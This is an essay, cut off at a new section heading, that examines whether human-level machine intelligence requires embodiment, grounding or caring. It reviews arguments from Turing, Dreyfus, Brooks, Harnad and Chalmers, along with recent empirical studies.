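# Does human-level machine intelligence need a body, caring and innovation?

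## The claim, and what "requires" can mean

Human-level machine intelligence is a machine's ability to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, about as well as people do them. These tasks include holding a conversation, proving a theorem and working out why an engine has stopped. People differ a good deal in how well they do them, and Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that a machine only has to perform within the human range. It need not copy the human brain to do so.

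General intelligence is the ability to cope with many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Engineers build or train a narrow system for a single kind of task, such as playing Go. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to classify. They are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose settings are adjusted to fit examples. They learn to predict text, and their developers usually train them further to answer, reason and act.

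Whether a machine is conscious, meaning that it has felt experience, is a separate question from how intelligent it is. Mice probably feel pain despite their limited intelligence, and a machine might do algebra without feeling anything.

Many people think machines will not reach human-level intelligence soon, if ever, because human intelligence depends on things machines lack. They usually name a body, caring about what happens, empathy, a life shared with others, and ingenuity.

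### An old list

The claim is much older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Typing hides looks and voice, which Turing considered an advantage because it separates people's physical capacities from their intellectual ones.

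Much of the paper answers critics. Some of them would accept everything that machines had done so far but say that no machine would ever do some particular thing. Turing listed sixteen examples, including being kind or resourceful, having initiative, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

People still draw up such lists. In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, Braga and Logan (2017) include curiosity, imagination, emotions, purpose, values, wisdom and humour among the traits they say no computer can have. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) give a shorter, more careful list: invention, inference, self-awareness and embodiment (having a body that senses and acts in the physical world). They grant that chatbots can follow complex arguments, but argue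 that chatbots have no knowledge of a body and so have "no needs and no curiosity".

Turing noticed that the critics seldom supported their statements. He guessed that they had seen thousands of machines that were ugly, served one narrow purpose each and showed little variety of behaviour, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. One known reason the machines of the day did so little was that they could store so little. Until shortly before 1950, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare.

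This explains how people could come to believe the claim on poor evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. A child who has never left England might correctly decide, by the same careless method, that people everywhere need sleep.

Turing also suspected that many of these objections were really about consciousness. He noted that describing a method by which a machine could do X doesn't impress the critic, because a mechanical method seems "rather base". The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Someone who insists on that is asking what machines feel rather than what they can do.

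The last item on the list, doing something really new, has a longer history. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed and never completed. She said that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing's replies to this are of unequal strength:

- Lovelace was describing the evidence she had, which gave her no reason to credit machines with originality. The Engine was in principle a universal computer: with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine. So if any digital machine can originate something, the Engine could have done so too.
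- A person's "original work" may itself be the growth of a seed that teaching planted.
- Machines often surprised Turing, because nobody sees at once all the consequences of what they have set up.

The point about surprise is the weakest. Bringsjord and colleagues object that programs surprise us because we were careless or not clever enough to foresee the result, which doesn't show that the program originated anything. That seems right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* replies to this criticism that people originate something in nearly every conversation, by producing new sentences that suit the occasion, and that nothing in the criticism rules out a computer doing the same. Language models now do this routinely, although a fitting new sentence is a much smaller thing than a new theory.

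Turing's best reply comes later in the paper, where he proposes machines that learn. The teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, so it is strange to say that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Language models fit this description closely, because engineers write the training procedure, which produces rules that nobody wrote.

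### The argument in four steps

With X standing for whichever trait is in dispute, the argument goes like this:

1. Human-level intelligence requires X.
2. Current AI lacks X.
3. X will be hard to give to a machine.
4. So human-level machine intelligence is far off, or impossible.

If steps 1 and 2 are true, today's AI is not at human level. Any conclusion about the future depends on step 3, and if X is only hard to give a machine, the argument supports only a delay. Concluding that human-level AI is impossible requires a stronger premise, that no machine could ever have X.

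Landgrebe and Smith try to supply something of the kind in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, that the brain is a complex system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts such a system. Rapaport replies that this shows at most that the task is practically impossible with the mathematics we have now. To show that it is logically impossible, they would have to prove that no new kind of model could succeed, and they don't. He also doubts that anyone needs a perfect model, because people act on imperfect predictions all the time and a machine that did so about as well would be good enough.

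Even the conclusion "far off" needs, in addition to step 3, an estimate of how quickly people are overcoming the difficulty, since a hard problem can still be solved within a few years. Step 2 also goes out of date. Braga and Logan wrote in 2017, before ChatGPT was released, so anyone repeating their argument in 2026 has to recheck what current AI lacks.

### Three meanings of "requires"

Step 1 is where most of the confusion gets in, because "requires" can mean at least three things.

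A constitutive requirement is part of what intelligence is. Generality is a clear example. Nobody calls a calculator intelligent, however good its arithmetic, because, as Pothos and Widdows explain, intelligence implies some ability to adapt and to transfer what one has learned. Better arithmetic would not make up for lacking that ability.

A developmental requirement is a trait needed to acquire intelligence, but not necessarily to keep it. Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, knows of no one who has lacked every sense from birth, including the senses of their own body, but thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop thought. An adult who lost every sense might go on thinking.

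A practical requirement is a trait needed for some of the tasks people do. Mending a boiler, for example, takes hands or a substitute for them. Pothos and Widdows use the boiler to argue that an education system built on written exams has taught people to call the person who writes down the fault and orders the parts intelligent, and the person who mends it less so. If they are right, Turing's line between physical and intellectual capacities may reflect the same prejudice. Still, a system that could diagnose the fault and talk someone through the repair would not obviously lack intelligence just because it had no hands.

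Even if a child who had never sensed anything would never come to think, it doesn't follow that a language model that handles only text cannot think. The model has never seen, heard or touched anything, but the premise is only about how human children develop. The argument also needs to show either that sensing is part of what thinking is, or that no thinker of any kind could develop without it. Neither follows from the premise. A baby has to learn from its senses, with a brain that evolution fitted for the purpose, whereas a language model learns by a different process from an enormous quantity of text, written by people who could see and hear. The dispute is about whether that process can produce thought, and the premise about children doesn't settle it.

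Chalmers distinguishes a thesis about humans from a thesis about all possible thinkers. He challenges the wider thesis by describing a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense. It might judge that one plus one is two, then prove that there are infinitely many primes. The description seems coherent, and Chalmers finds no well-supported theory of concepts that rules it out, though he admits his case is far from conclusive. If a pure thinker is possible, sensing is not constitutive of thought, even if human infants depend on it.

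A pure thinker still could not fully grasp the concept of red or know how to ride a bicycle. How much such gaps matter depends on the task. Chalmers reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 on law school exams and similar tests with and without image input, and that the scores were usually equal or very close. So sensing could be indispensable to a growing child and to anyone matching paint, but add almost nothing in a law exam.

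Turing also addressed the developmental version of the claim. A machine taught like a child would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. He thought this need not worry us, and cited Helen Keller, the deafblind American author, to show that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev (2023), in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, object that Keller lost her sight and hearing only at nineteen months, and that her education relied on the senses she still had. The objection is fair, because Keller's case shows only that a person can do without sight and hearing, not without every sense. She also had a human brain, which no machine has.

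Another mistake is to settle step 1 by definition. Efimov and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as the ability of a robot to achieve goals in four domains, two of them physical. A system with no access to the physical world therefore fails, whatever else it can do. Braga and Logan do something similar. They admit that they arrived at their list "subjectively", and say that they want to protect a humane idea of intelligence. They are free to use the word that way, but if a machine without a body did the work of lawyers, accountants and mathematicians as well as those people do it, refusing to call it intelligent would not protect their jobs. On the definition by tasks, a trait is constitutive only if no system could have the ability to do the tasks without it, and that has to be argued separately for each trait.

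### Only one agreed example

Such arguments are hard to make because humans are the only example of general intelligence that everybody accepts. Every human has had a body, a liver, a childhood, hunger and relatives. Nobody thinks that reasoning as such needs a liver, yet the fact that these traits accompany intelligence is as much evidence that a liver is necessary as that a childhood is. Telling a necessary trait from an accidental one requires either examples of intelligence that have some of these traits but not others, or an explanation of how the trait contributes to intelligence.

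There are a few such cases among humans, including Keller, but no one has grown up without needs. Pothos and Widdows collect evidence that dogs solve spatial puzzles, that chimpanzees shape tools before using them, and that some crows make hooked tools to catch insects. These animals have bodies and needs, and dogs and chimpanzees also have busy social lives, yet none of them does science. So those traits are not enough for human-level intelligence, but the animals don't show whether something could reach that level without them.

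Philosophers therefore turn to imagined cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether intelligent creatures from another part of the universe would have to be able to do everything on Turing's list. It calls it "unduly chauvinistic" to insist that they enjoy the very things we enjoy, but allows that an intelligent creature perhaps ought to be able to enjoy something. We can usefully test any proposed requirement this way, by removing what is peculiar to humans and seeing whether a more general trait remains. Pothos and Widdows say that our notion of intelligence should have room for agents with other kinds of body or none, but a few pages later they propose that intelligence requires embodiment. These claims seem incompatible unless the requirement applies only to human-like intelligence.

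A machine could be the second example of human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, think one already is, but the critics deny this.

Turing accused critics of generalising about machines from a poor sample. Generalising about intelligence from one species is the same mistake with a smaller sample. But the human case is still evidence, because it is the one design that everybody agrees has worked. Anyone who proposes to leave out a large part of it should explain what will serve the same function.

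### Performance, competence and two senses of caring

Step 2, that current AI lacks X, is hard to establish because nobody observes an ability directly. Testers observe performance, which is what a system does on a test, and use it to infer competence, which is the underlying ability. A student who has memorised the answers performs better than her competence warrants, and a student with a fever performs worse. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction from cognitive science to machines that match people on many tasks but also fail in ways people don't. Some of those failures may reveal a deep difference in underlying capacity, while others are superficial.

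Turing recognised that a machine might fail to pass for a man in his game and yet think in some way of its own. Similarly, a man pretending to be a machine would be exposed at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, even though he can think. To guard against the opposite error of crediting a machine with understanding it lacks, Turing pointed to the oral examination, which teachers use to discover whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined asking a machine that had written a sonnet why it chose a summer's day and not a winter's day. Someone who had only memorised the poem would struggle to answer such questions.

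In March 2025, Pothos and Widdows asked ChatGPT to draw a chessboard at the start of a game and a C major scale. The pictures had flair but got basic facts wrong. This failure is easy to overinterpret. ChatGPT could no doubt have said in words how many squares a chessboard has, and Pothos and Widdows attribute the errors to poor perception rather than poor thinking. Five weeks later, after an upgrade, the drawings were more accurate.

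"Caring" has two senses, and one has to know which is meant before testing for it. One is having stakes, which means that outcomes can go well or badly for the thing in question. A thirsty animal has a stake in finding water. The other is concern for others, which means being motivated to act by another's good. Jefferson was talking about stakes when he said that no mechanism could feel "grief when its valves fuse", and so are Pothos and Widdows when they say that chatbots have no needs. The critics who told Turing that no machine would ever be kind were talking about concern for others.

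In people, having something at stake and caring about others usually come together, but a thoroughly selfish person has plenty at stake and little concern for anyone else. The reverse case is harder to judge. Suppose a machine works tirelessly for a patient's recovery, although nothing can go well or badly for the machine itself. Some would call that concern, while others would call it good nursing by something that feels no concern. Either way, it takes further argument to conclude that a machine without needs will never act for anyone's good, or that something matters to a machine because it replies kindly.

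## Whether intelligence needs a body

People who say that intelligence needs a body mean different things by "body". In the ordinary sense, a body is a physical thing that the world can damage, such as a cat's body or a factory robot's. A simulated body exists only inside a computer model of physical space. It has limbs and can fall over, but it cannot be physically damaged. A program that browses the web, runs code and reads the error messages has neither kind of body, although it acts and receives feedback on its actions.

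Writers disagree about what counts as embodiment, so two of them could agree about what every possible machine can do and still disagree about whether intelligence needs embodiment. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, define an embodied system as one that is autonomous, takes in information through sensors, acts on its surroundings and keeps its identity over time. It may be "physical, biological, or simulated", so a character in a realistic enough computer game could qualify. Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, treats the body as less important than the relation between an agent and the environment it acts in. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, count only presence in physical space as embodiment and call other environments digital.

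### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case for a physical body, at a time when AI programs applied explicit rules to facts that programmers had typed in. Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued roughly as follows:

1. Intelligent behaviour depends on recognising patterns and on sensing what matters in a situation.
2. People do this by grasping a whole, somewhat vaguely, and letting it settle what the details mean.
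3. A digital computer can only start from separate, definite details and combine them by explicit rules.
4. People can do better because they have bodies, and bodily skills are not sets of rules.
5. So a digital computer without such a body cannot match human intelligence.

He gives good examples of grasping the whole before the parts. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Someone who expects water but drinks milk tastes neither at first, and recognises the milk only after guessing correctly what it is.

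Movement works in a similar way. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until the body takes over, and Dreyfus doubts that the driver then keeps following the same rules unconsciously. Two nearby points on the skin can need quite different movements to reach, as people find when they try to scratch the middle of their back. People make these movements without doing geometry, but the programmers of early robot arms had to calculate them.

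Sensing what matters also involves what philosophers call the frame problem, which is how a program can determine which of its stored facts to revise when something in the world changes. Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, proposed giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that would list the facts normally relevant there. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, replies that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party, which would require another description, and so on without end. No one could list all the relevant facts in advance, either. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past performance, but it may matter more that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner.

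Dreyfus was right that programmers would not get far by writing such rules, but he was wrong about what else a digital computer could do. In 1972 his most striking example was speech, because people hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. The machines of the day could tell apart between 20 and 100 sound patterns, and Dreyfus thought further progress unlikely. Phones now take dictation, using software that has no body. The software learned from recordings and uses the surrounding words to settle an ambiguous sound, which is close to the dependence of parts on wholes that he described. Dreyfus had considered two ways of recognising a pattern, by explicit rules and by bodily skill, and training a neural network on examples turned out to be a third. So the fact that people recognise speech without rules doesn't show that recognising speech takes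 a body.

Even the physical examples are out of date. Dreyfus suggested that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. The MIT researcher Seymour Papert made fun of this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) and picked it out as the best of Dreyfus's arguments. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2024) report that their robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players.

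In 2007 Dreyfus put more weight on another point, that what counts as relevant depends on who is judging it. People in a warm classroom are inclined to open a window because they dislike being hot and have hands that fit the catch. To act intelligently in our world, he concluded, a machine would need "a model of a body very much like ours", along with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He thought nobody had any chance of building one.

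This is harder to dismiss, but it confuses having human needs with knowing about them. A language model has read countless complaints about stuffy rooms and can advise a teacher to open the window without ever having been hot. Its knowledge may be patchy where nobody wrote things down. That would make it worse at some tasks, and testers could find out which. Dreyfus also granted in 1972 that nothing in principle prevented someone from building an artificial agent with a body, using components sufficiently like those of human beings. His argument was always limited to digital computers.

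### Starting with insects

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who also worked at MIT, agreed that AI had begun at the wrong end. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he argued from the history of life:

1. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to the first insects and vertebrates, and far less time to get from there to people. Writing is only about five thousand years old.
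2. So perceiving and moving about in a changing world is the hard part of intelligence, and language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do that.
3. A creature that keeps sensing its surroundings does not need an internal model of them, because the world is always up to date.
4. So engineers should begin with simple but complete robots in the real world, and add abilities layer by layer.

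His robots worked this way. In one, the lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander and a third sent it towards distant places. No part of the robot held a map or a plan of the whole.

This argument is about how to acquire intelligence, so it bears on the developmental claim and not on what intelligence is. Its weakest step is inferring that an ability is hard to engineer from how long it took to evolve. Pocket calculators are easy to make, though evolution never produced one. There is good independent evidence that perception and movement are hard to engineer. Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers play chess and do mathematics than grasp an object. But this difficulty is no reason to think that mathematics depends on the ability to grasp objects, and language models learned to write essays and prove theorems without first learning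 to move around a room.

Dreyfus admired Brooks's approach but thought his robots avoided the frame problem instead of solving it. They reacted to a few fixed features of their surroundings, much as ants do, and learned nothing. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then moved from insect-like robots to Cog, a humanoid robot they hoped would speak and handle objects. According to Dreyfus, the project achieved none of its goals, and Cog ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that progress had just been slower than expected, and blamed a shortage of graduate students.

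The computer scientist Oren Etzioni gave a reply that looks stronger now than it can have looked at the time. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) accepted that researchers might want to study complete agents in real environments, but held that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experimenting in them costs much less. A program working among other people's files has to cope with changes it didn't make, and it can cause a real loss by deleting the wrong folder. It can also follow Brooks's advice about models by listing a folder's contents before each command instead of relying on its memory of them. Brooks's argument for constant sensing and acting therefore supports interaction, but doesn't show that the interaction has to be physical.

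### Words and the things they stand for

The remaining classic argument concerns meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each unknown string of characters is defined by more unknown strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Codebreakers can decipher ancient scripts in a similar way, but they already know a language and what the world is like.

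Harnad uses "symbol system" in a strict sense, to mean a system that combines tokens by rules that depend only on their shapes. He argues that any meaning the tokens have comes from people who interpret them, as with the words in a book, whereas the meanings of our own thoughts do not depend on an outside interpreter. He concludes that thinking cannot consist only of manipulating symbols by their shapes, and that at least some symbols must connect with things in another way, which is called "grounding".

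Harnad proposed that words get their meaning through the senses. When we look at horses, we form internal copies of their shapes, which let us tell one horse from another. From these copies we learn to pick out the features that separate horses from everything else, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever has those features. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way can then learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes".

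Grounding words in the senses requires much less than a body. A camera and a network that learns from its pictures might be enough, and Harnad named neural networks as a natural candidate for the learning. Once enough words are grounded, others can be learnt from definitions, and he does not say that every word needs its own connection to the senses. How many words must be grounded first is an open question.

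Harnad was writing about programs with hand-made symbols. A language model works instead with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. Training moves the vectors of two words closer together if the words turn up in similar contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that the old worry returns in this new form, since the numbers come from text and lead only to more text. They also found that people use "grounding" for five different things:

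- referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for;
- sensorimotor grounding, its connection to perception and movement;
- relational grounding, its connections to other words;
- communicative grounding, the common understanding that speakers establish with each other;
- epistemic grounding, its connection to a store of facts.

The dictionary puzzle is about reference, and showing that a model has no sensorimotor grounding does not by itself show that its words refer to nothing.

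Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models trained only on text do refer to things in the world. On the kind of theory they favour, an internal state stands for a thing if it carries information about that thing through some chain of causes, and if the system's history has given the state the function of tracking that thing, so that it can misrepresent it. Text meets the first condition, because people write that Paris is north of Marseille as a result of where the two cities are. Training a model to predict text does not obviously meet the second, because it may only give the model the function of being right about what people write next, not about Paris. But people then rate the model's answers, partly on whether they are true, and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this extra training meets the second condition.

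By the same reasoning, a model that only learns to match captions to pictures might fail to refer to things in the world, even though it has been shown images of them. So they conclude that neither a body nor a camera is necessary or sufficient for reference. They do not claim that the models understand what they write.

Human ratings are a doubtful connection to the world because raters reward answers that look right to them, so a convincing falsehood scores as well as the truth. The connection is firmer when something other than opinion checks the answer, as when a model writes code and a computer runs it. Still, raters are usually right about simple facts, such as where Paris is, and children also learn many words from adults who are sometimes mistaken.

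Critics of language models have made some predictions that can be checked. Chalmers quotes the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who wrote in 2020 that a system that learns only from the form of language would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" of intelligence. In their best-known example, a clever octopus taps the cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their replies. When one of them asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it knows nothing about bears or sticks. Language models now answer questions like this sensibly. Unlike the octopus, they have been trained on many texts about bears, but they too learned from form. One can still maintain that the models mean nothing by their advice, but that is no longer a disagreement about which tasks a machine can do.

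### Grounding with or without a body

Fellous and colleagues, reporting on an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, hypothesize that general intelligence requires a body, though a body may not be enough. Their reasons are that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, that many animals behave intelligently without language, and that evolution leads continuously from the abilities of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to ours. They suspect that language models show only "simulated general intelligence", and that a body may be key to achieving real general intelligence.

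Fellous and colleagues describe humans and animals as proofs by existence. Such a proof can show that something is possible, as birds did for flight with feathers, without showing that every feature of the example is necessary. Their argument also depends heavily on the broad definition of intelligence they suggest, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism "learn, survive and reproduce". Something that doesn't reproduce fails this definition however well it reasons. And because they count a simulated body as a body, nobody would have to build a robot even if their hypothesis were true.

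Ma and Narayanan argue for the opposite conclusion. They hold that an agent is intelligent if it has four properties, and that it can have all of them without a body:

- **Motivation** means ranking some states of the world above others and working towards the better ones. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so the values must come from something outside the symbols. Survival is one possible source, but they regard it as simply a long and difficult goal.
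- **Prediction** does not even need grounding. Language models got good at it from the statistics of text.
- **Understanding causes** comes from acting and seeing what changes. The environment must have consistent rules, but it can be digital.
- **Learning from experience** takes a way of valuing outcomes and a way of improving on them. Programs have done both in digital environments, for example in teaching themselves Go.

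The argument depends on whether these four properties amount to intelligence. Ma and Narayanan chose them by arguing that an agent with all four would satisfy each of five published definitions. One of these, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in "a wide range of environments". But an agent could have all four properties and still achieve its goals in only a narrow range of environments.

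A small program that learns its way through a maze of a hundred squares has all four properties to some degree, though it is useless outside the maze. It prefers the exit to the other squares, predicts where a step will take it, finds out by trying which steps the walls block, and does better each time. If that is enough for intelligence, then intelligence needs no body, but this result matters little to anyone asking about human-level machines. If intelligence requires a high degree of all four properties across many kinds of task, Ma and Narayanan would have to show that an agent without a body can have all four together at that level. They show only that none of the properties explicitly requires a body.

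The definition also deliberately excludes emotion, consciousness and the ability to create new goals, which Ma and Narayanan classify as features of human intelligence, not of intelligence as such. It is reasonable to treat emotion and consciousness as separate questions. Excluding the creation of goals is harder to justify, because much skilled work, including most scientific research, consists partly in deciding what to work on.

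They illustrate their view with an imaginary agent, a language model with tools and a memory, that has to earn a set amount of money online by a deadline. It might sell code fixes, build small programs, compare the returns and expand whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers money and gets past websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas. The agent does depend on the human's body, and it would have no customers in a world without bodies. But a manager who phones instructions to a warehouse also depends on other people's hands, and we don't consider her less intelligent for it.

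A more serious objection is that digital environments carry too little information. The philosopher Michael Polanyi drew attention to "tacit knowledge", which people gain through experience and cannot put into words. Ma and Narayanan answer partly with the sampling theorem, under which a continuous signal can be reconstructed exactly from separate measurements taken at more than twice its highest frequency. A sound with no frequency above 20,000 hertz, for instance, needs a little over 40,000 measurements a second. So being digital is no obstacle in itself. But the theorem applies to signals that somebody has measured, and most of what a joiner's hands feel has never been recorded.

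Ma and Narayanan concede that AI will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital world is so hard to build, and that bodily experience may be the only feasible way to learn how physical things behave. Fellous and colleagues accept simulated bodies, so the two camps differ little in practice. So far, though, Ma and Narayanan's first concession looks unnecessary, because the most general AI systems have come from training on text, images and code, not from robotics.

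### Hawking, and people who never had the ability

Stephen Hawking often comes up in this debate. Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who think AI already has human-level intelligence, point out that he interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence.

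This argument is sound against the constitutive claim. If the ability to move were part of what intelligence is, a person who lost it would become less intelligent. Hawking had motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control the muscles, and he was already using a wheelchair when he worked out in 1974 that black holes give off radiation.

The developmental claim is that one cannot acquire intelligence without a body. Hawking's case is not evidence for or against this, because he learned of his illness at twenty-one, after he had crawled, walked, handled toys, talked and taken a physics degree. He kept his intelligence as he became paralysed, but that doesn't show he could have acquired it without a body.

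Even against the constitutive claim, Hawking's case is evidence only about movement, because he could see and hear, and he got hungry and tired. Will Conner, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the essay on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, objects to grouping Hawking with a brain in a vat, as though he had not been an embodied human being. Conner adds that the better reason for requiring a body is that general intelligence needs feedback from an environment, not that bodies are special. If so, a digital environment might supply that feedback.

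Testing the developmental claim requires studying people who never had the ability in question. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 people born blind with two sighted groups, one of 20 people and one of 35. Participants ordered animals by size, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the odd one out. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour.

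The pattern of answers suggested that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Knowing that a bat is a mammal, for instance, gives a good idea of how its skin feels. Blind people don't seem to simply remember what sighted people tell them, because the two groups disagreed most about colour, the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. So reasoning can fill in much of what a missing sense would have provided.

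A similar result holds for limbs. Some psychologists hold that we understand other people's actions by silently rehearsing them with the parts of the brain that control our own movements. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, studied people born with no arms or very short ones, who could not rehearse arm movements this way. In eight experiments, these participants recognised, predicted and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people, though with some variation between individuals.

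These results are strong evidence that no single sense or limb is indispensable. They do not show that a child could do without all of them, since everyone in these studies had several working senses and a body that moved.

### A mind that never had a body

No human case will settle whether a mind could exist without a body, so philosophers have imagined cases instead. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in air so still that he feels nothing, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed. Chalmers notes that the floating man does not quite fit the argument, because he has senses and only lacks the use of them. He could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers's pure thinker, which can do arithmetic but has never been able to sense, is a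 clearer case.

Chalmers argues that if we can coherently conceive of a pure thinker, then one is possible unless some specific obstacle rules it out. For each obstacle he considers, he finds that a strong thesis would rule out a pure thinker, but the evidence supports a weaker one. For the body, the strong thesis is that all thinking partly consists of bodily processes, and the weak one is that some thinking does. Seeing is probably part of the concept of red, but it is much less plausible that it is part of the concept of two, and most of the evidence on mathematical concepts is against it. Lawrence Barsalou, a psychologist who holds that all human concepts have a sensory basis, still allows that AI systems might have concepts without one.

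Someone could still insist that thinking has a hidden nature that involves the senses and that science will one day discover. The pure thinker would then be doing something else. Chalmers calls this "schminking" and replies that a machine that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks. That reply is enough for human-level machine intelligence, which depends on whether the machine can do the work.

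One weakness of the argument is that being able to imagine something is poor evidence that anyone could make it. A pure thinker that proves theorems may be possible in principle, but the only way to create one may be to copy a mind that once had senses. Language models are an intermediate case. They take in and produce text, so they are not completely cut off, and the text they take in comes from people with bodies.

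### What text leaves out

If text contained everything people learn through their bodies, a model trained only on text should describe the world much as people do. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations were. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six modalities. The researchers could also use the answers to reconstruct the colour wheel, in which violet lies next to red, and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together because they sound alike.

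Xu and colleagues (2025) found a clearer limit. Their paper, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), compared the ratings that models and people gave to about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some questions had little to do with the body, such as how pleasant a word is. Others asked how much people experience what the word names through sight, touch or smell, or which part of the body they use to act on it. Models resembled people most on the non-bodily questions, less on those about the senses, and least on those about movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on the visual questions.

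So text alone does leave a gap, which is largest, as one would expect, for what hands and feet do. But the study measured how closely the models' concepts match ours, not how well the models reason with them. The blind participants' answers about colour also differed from those of sighted people, and nobody would conclude that they were less intelligent. Adding images narrowed the gap, which suggests that it comes from missing information. Cameras, recordings and touch sensors can supply some of that information to a system without a body. This would presumably help a model that advises physiotherapists, but probably not one that checks contracts.

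### Robots run by general models

A body is a practical requirement for packing a box. The question here is how hard it is to give a body to a machine that is already fairly intelligent, and there are recent results on this.

Google DeepMind (November 2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept on one kind of job. If that rate held for every part, the robot would get about 40 in 1,000 wrong, so a factory would want someone nearby. Even so, the result is a large advance on the 1960s, when, according to Dreyfus, an elaborate robot arm at MIT was rumoured to have still not been programmed to move.

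In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, luck could move the score by about five points either way, and simulation is more forgiving than the real world. But even partial success is some evidence against the view that intelligence has to be built up from bodily skill, because these models learned language and reasoning first.

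It is just as clear that bodily skill lags behind. A model that fails 39% of the time at physical tasks in a simulator is not yet reliable at them, even if it does well on a law exam. This fits Moravec's observation, as well as Xu and colleagues' finding that models resemble people least in movement. Practice with real or simulated bodies is the obvious remedy, and Ma and Narayanan may well be right that nothing else will be efficient enough for physical know-how.

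How much this counts against human-level intelligence depends on which tasks are cognitive. Another Daily Nous commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, then set motor control aside as a human peculiarity. That seems inconsistent. A consistent rule would count the thinking in a physical job, such as diagnosing the broken boiler, but not the strength or dexterity. Under that rule, needing someone else to do the physical work doesn't count against the intelligence of Hawking or a machine. If dexterity counts as well, today's machines fall short, but the robot results suggest that the shortfall is temporary.

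Some people who think intelligence needs a body would not change their minds however high a robot's success rate was. They think a living body matters because it can be hurt and will die, which gives its owner a reason to care what happens. In their view, a robot has no such reason, because it loses nothing when it drops a gearbox.

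## Whether intelligence needs something at stake

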